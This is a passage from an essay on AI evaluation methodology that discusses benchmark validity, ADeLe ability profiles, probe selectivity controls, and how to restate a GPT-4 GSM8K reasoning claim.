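Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues filled in similar cards for existing benchmarks, including false-belief stories. Those stories test only the understanding of beliefs, while many psychologists also count understanding other people's emotions as part of theory of mind. Evaluators can therefore use the card to narrow their claim about a model's theory of mind without rerunning the test. The card can't show that the chosen theory is right, and Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues accept that two evaluators could fill it in differently. They also warn that a card built on human concepts won't stop readers from thinking of a model as a person.

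*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) proposes an audit procedure called epistematics. Under its main test, a benchmark fails if a system without the claimed mechanism can pass it, or if the benchmark can't single out a system that has the mechanism.

Kalaitzidis's worked example is a proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn on their own from the world. They would judge such a machine partly by how many attempts it needs to learn a new task, compared with a person, and by how many hours of speech it needs to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis objects that both tests measure only results, not how the machine got them. The proposal draws on cybernetics, in which a system learns by acting on its surroundings and correcting itself based on what happens. But a machine that had trained on enough similar tasks beforehand might also need few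 attempts. He suggests interrupting the feedback during the test, because a machine that depends on it should then learn worse, while one relying on earlier training should perform much as before.

That is a useful experiment, and neither of the proposed tests includes it. But the standard behind it is too strict for most purposes. Different mechanisms can always produce the same answers on a finite test, so hardly any test of behaviour could single out one mechanism. An evaluator can still learn a lot from a result that is much more likely under one explanation than another. Dupoux and his colleagues could also reply that they borrowed ideas from cybernetics without accepting all its requirements. Kalaitzidis says that evaluators should reject his procedure if its tests are no better than standard benchmarks at telling mechanisms apart or at predicting behaviour in new conditions. His audit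 is an argument about a proposal, so it doesn't show whether they are better.

Researchers could test all three by giving some readers a benchmark paper, giving others the same paper with a completed card or audit, and asking both groups which conclusions follow from the score.

### Tests on which explanations disagree

Writing down a claim exposes it to criticism, but to choose between explanations, an evaluator needs a test whose result would depend on which one is true. For example, a model might score highly on school word problems because it recalls published answers, because it matches each problem to a familiar type and uses all the numbers in it, or because it works out how the quantities relate.

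| Change to the problem | Recalls answers | Matches familiar types | Works out the relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers, same steps | Large fall | Little change | Little change |
| An irrelevant number added | Little change | Large fall | Little change |
| Familiar steps combined in a new way | Large fall | Large fall | Smaller fall |

No single row separates all three explanations. In the second row, the irrelevant number doesn't change the correct answer, so a model that recognised the problem could still recite that answer. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' tests, irrelevant remarks lowered some models' scores far more than new names and numbers did. This fits matching better than the other two explanations but doesn't rule them out.

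A model may use different methods on different questions, so the size of a drop in accuracy matters too. If a model answers 5 per cent of the questions only by recall, changing the numbers should lower its score by about 5 points. The new numbers may also make the arithmetic harder. To measure this, an evaluator can give the model just the sums from both versions, without the stories, as a control. If accuracy on the sums falls by 3 points, recall can account for only about 2 points of a 5-point drop.

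Bean and colleagues recommend similar controls for other unwanted influences. If a test of common sense depends on facts about the world, the evaluator should check whether the model knows those facts. If answers must follow a strict format, she should test separately whether the model can follow it, or allow retries. Another control is to compare the model with humans, as was done with the altered false-belief stories.

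Success on a new task is better evidence if the evaluator predicted it before seeing any results, because some account of what the model can and can't do would fit almost any pattern after the fact. She should also repeat the check for each new version of a model, because training can produce versions that score alike on the original test but behave differently elsewhere.

### Predicting success from a question's demands

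Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues made such predictions for single questions in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). *Nature* published their study in April 2026. They begin by criticising average scores, such as the model DeepSeek-R1's 79.8 per cent on AIME problems, because an average gives the same forecast for the easiest problem in the set as for the hardest.

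Their method, ADeLe, rates every question on 18 scales that run from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two record how unusual the question is and how much material it contains. The Sally-Anne story, for instance, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. People wrote a description of each level, and GPT-4o applied the descriptions to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which gave 289,944 ratings.

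ADeLe's scale for the amount of material accounts for errors that add up over a task. Ten easy additions are no harder to understand than one, but a model is less likely to get all ten right, and an evaluator could mistake this for weak arithmetic. ADeLe rates the ten additions higher for amount of material but the same for quantitative reasoning.

To profile a model, Zhou and colleagues plot how its success rate falls as each demand rises, then summarise each curve as one ability level. In their example, a model with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities is given a question that demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that it will fail because its second ability is too low. Unlike Epoch's index or a factor analysis, the profile doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample, and the scales are named before anyone sees a score.

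To forecast a model's performance, they trained a small predictor on the model's past successes and failures. It uses a new question's ratings, along with a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly. Its forecasts were better than those of predictors that work directly from the question's text, especially for tasks and benchmarks left out of the training. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something general about what makes questions hard for the 15 models tested.

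The explanation is less well supported than the prediction. Zhou and colleagues describe their account of success and failure as "causal", and Microsoft's summary of the work, *ADeLe*, refers to "underlying capabilities that drive their performance". But a rating is GPT-4o's estimate of what a question requires, based on descriptions that people wrote, and a model may solve the question in another way. The researchers also expected a question's unusualness, length and guessability to account for an important part of the predictable success, and none of these is an ability of the model. They recommend using the trained predictor rather than comparing ability with demand directly. The predictor can exploit any pattern in the ratings, so its accuracy doesn't confirm that a model failed because its level was 2 and the question demanded 4.

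An evaluator could test the causal claim by rewriting questions to demand more of one ability while keeping the other demands the same. If success falls by the predicted amount for a model with a low level of that ability, and hardly at all for a model with a high level, the result supports the explanation, because a different result would have counted against it.

The profiles are still more informative than the benchmarks' own labels. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks lack questions at some levels of the ability they are supposed to measure, and also require unstated abilities. Larger models had more knowledge, while models that write out their working gained most in reasoning and, more surprisingly, in understanding other minds. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues propose asking how much language models reason instead of whether they can. A scale allows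 for degrees, but it leaves open whether a model at level 4 reaches its answers by the same means as a person at level 4.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers who want to know how a model reaches its answers can examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from those numbers, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Because the probe is itself trained, it may have learned this distinction on its own, so its success doesn't prove that the model represents parts of speech.

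In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised a control to show how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. They gave every word a random label, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3, and trained a probe to predict the labels. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. Suppose one probe scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 93 per cent on random labels, and another scores 96 and 70. The second is slightly less accurate but is much better evidence about the language model.

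Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, an early language model, and found that popular probes had low selectivity. Probes on ELMo's first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second layer, but they were much less selective. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the first layer represented grammar better, but the control made that conclusion doubtful.

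Even a selective probe shows only that a model's activations contain the information. The same limit applies to the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues read from activations. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the answers change, as Nanda and colleagues did with their network for modular addition.

Newer tools for studying a model's internals can mislead in the same way as a benchmark score. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), for example, found that the apparent disorder in networks that multiply came from the transform earlier researchers had used, not from the networks themselves. Repeating an internal analysis with a different tool is therefore as useful as rewording the questions in a behavioral test.

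Labels for a model's components need the same care. A researcher who calls a component the reasoning circuit because it is active during word problems has named it from a correlation, much as others named their factors. If the label is right, suppressing the component should hurt performance on reasoning problems but not on tasks that need only recall. If it hurts both equally, the label is wrong or at least too narrow.

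### When a ranking is enough

All of this takes time, and many developers don't need it. A team that has trained 20 versions of a model wants to know which to keep. If the benchmark ranks the best version first, the team doesn't need to know what the benchmark measures or why that version won. Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks on the basis of such rankings, and the stable order of the models on the second ImageNet supports his defence.

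Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that critics and defenders of benchmarks are often talking about different uses of the same number. A developer can use a benchmark as a compass, to see whether changes are improving a model. A regulator or a customer may want a certificate that the model is good enough for a particular purpose, which requires the level of the score to be meaningful. In interviews Koyejo cites, practitioners of all kinds used benchmarks to compare models. Academics thought public benchmarks suitable for tracking progress, while those working on products and policy often found them inadequate for important decisions.

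The consequences of a mistake also depend on how a score is used. A developer who uses a misleading score to guide training wastes some training time. If a misleading score is used to approve a system that isn't ready, the harm falls mostly on people who had no say in the test. A company can run a pilot first, but a regulator often has to decide on published evidence or act after the damage is done. By then, developers may be training for whatever score the rule requires.

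However, Koyejo writes that the validity of rankings "has to be earned", and he cites work that Hardt co-wrote on how training for a type of test distorts comparisons between families of models. Suppose model A would get 70 per cent on a benchmark and model B 73 per cent if neither had trained on similar questions. If A's developer adds thousands of such questions to its training and A gains 5 points, A leads by 75 to 73. More test questions would only make the wrong order look more certain. Giving both models the same training on such questions before the test would be a better check.

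Jo and Wilson make a related reply to those who regard benchmarks as engineering tools. They accept quick, rough tests, but point out that even a rough ranking involves a judgement about which variation is noise. Problems usually arise later, when someone quotes the score in an argument about safety or general intelligence. A team that publishes a benchmark for ranking could prevent some of these problems by stating that purpose next to the results.

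### One claim rewritten

One example is the claim that GPT-4's score of 92 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, shows that it reasons. Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K in detail and judged it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems. They also thought that its questions had probably appeared in some models' training data, and that the benchmark's makers should have explained how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning in general. The makers had said that the problems test reading comprehension as well as logic.

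The score therefore supports a statement about school word problems, with some allowance for earlier exposure. The results with irrelevant remarks are relevant but come from a study of several models, so they justify a warning about GPT-4 and no exact figure. To keep the word "reasons", an evaluator would first have to define it, perhaps as choosing the right steps for problems that combine familiar operations in new ways. She would then have to test GPT-4 on such problems, with controls for reading and arithmetic. Good results would justify saying that it reasons in this limited sense. A claim about the process that produces the answers would need evidence from inside the model. On the evidence described here, the claim should read:

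> GPT-4 answered 92 per cent of the GSM8K test problems correctly. It can probably solve most new school word problems of the same kind, though its accuracy on them may be lower if its training data included some of the test problems or close copies. Adding irrelevant details to problems has caused other language models to make many more mistakes, and may do the same to GPT-4. The score does not show how GPT-4 reaches its answers.
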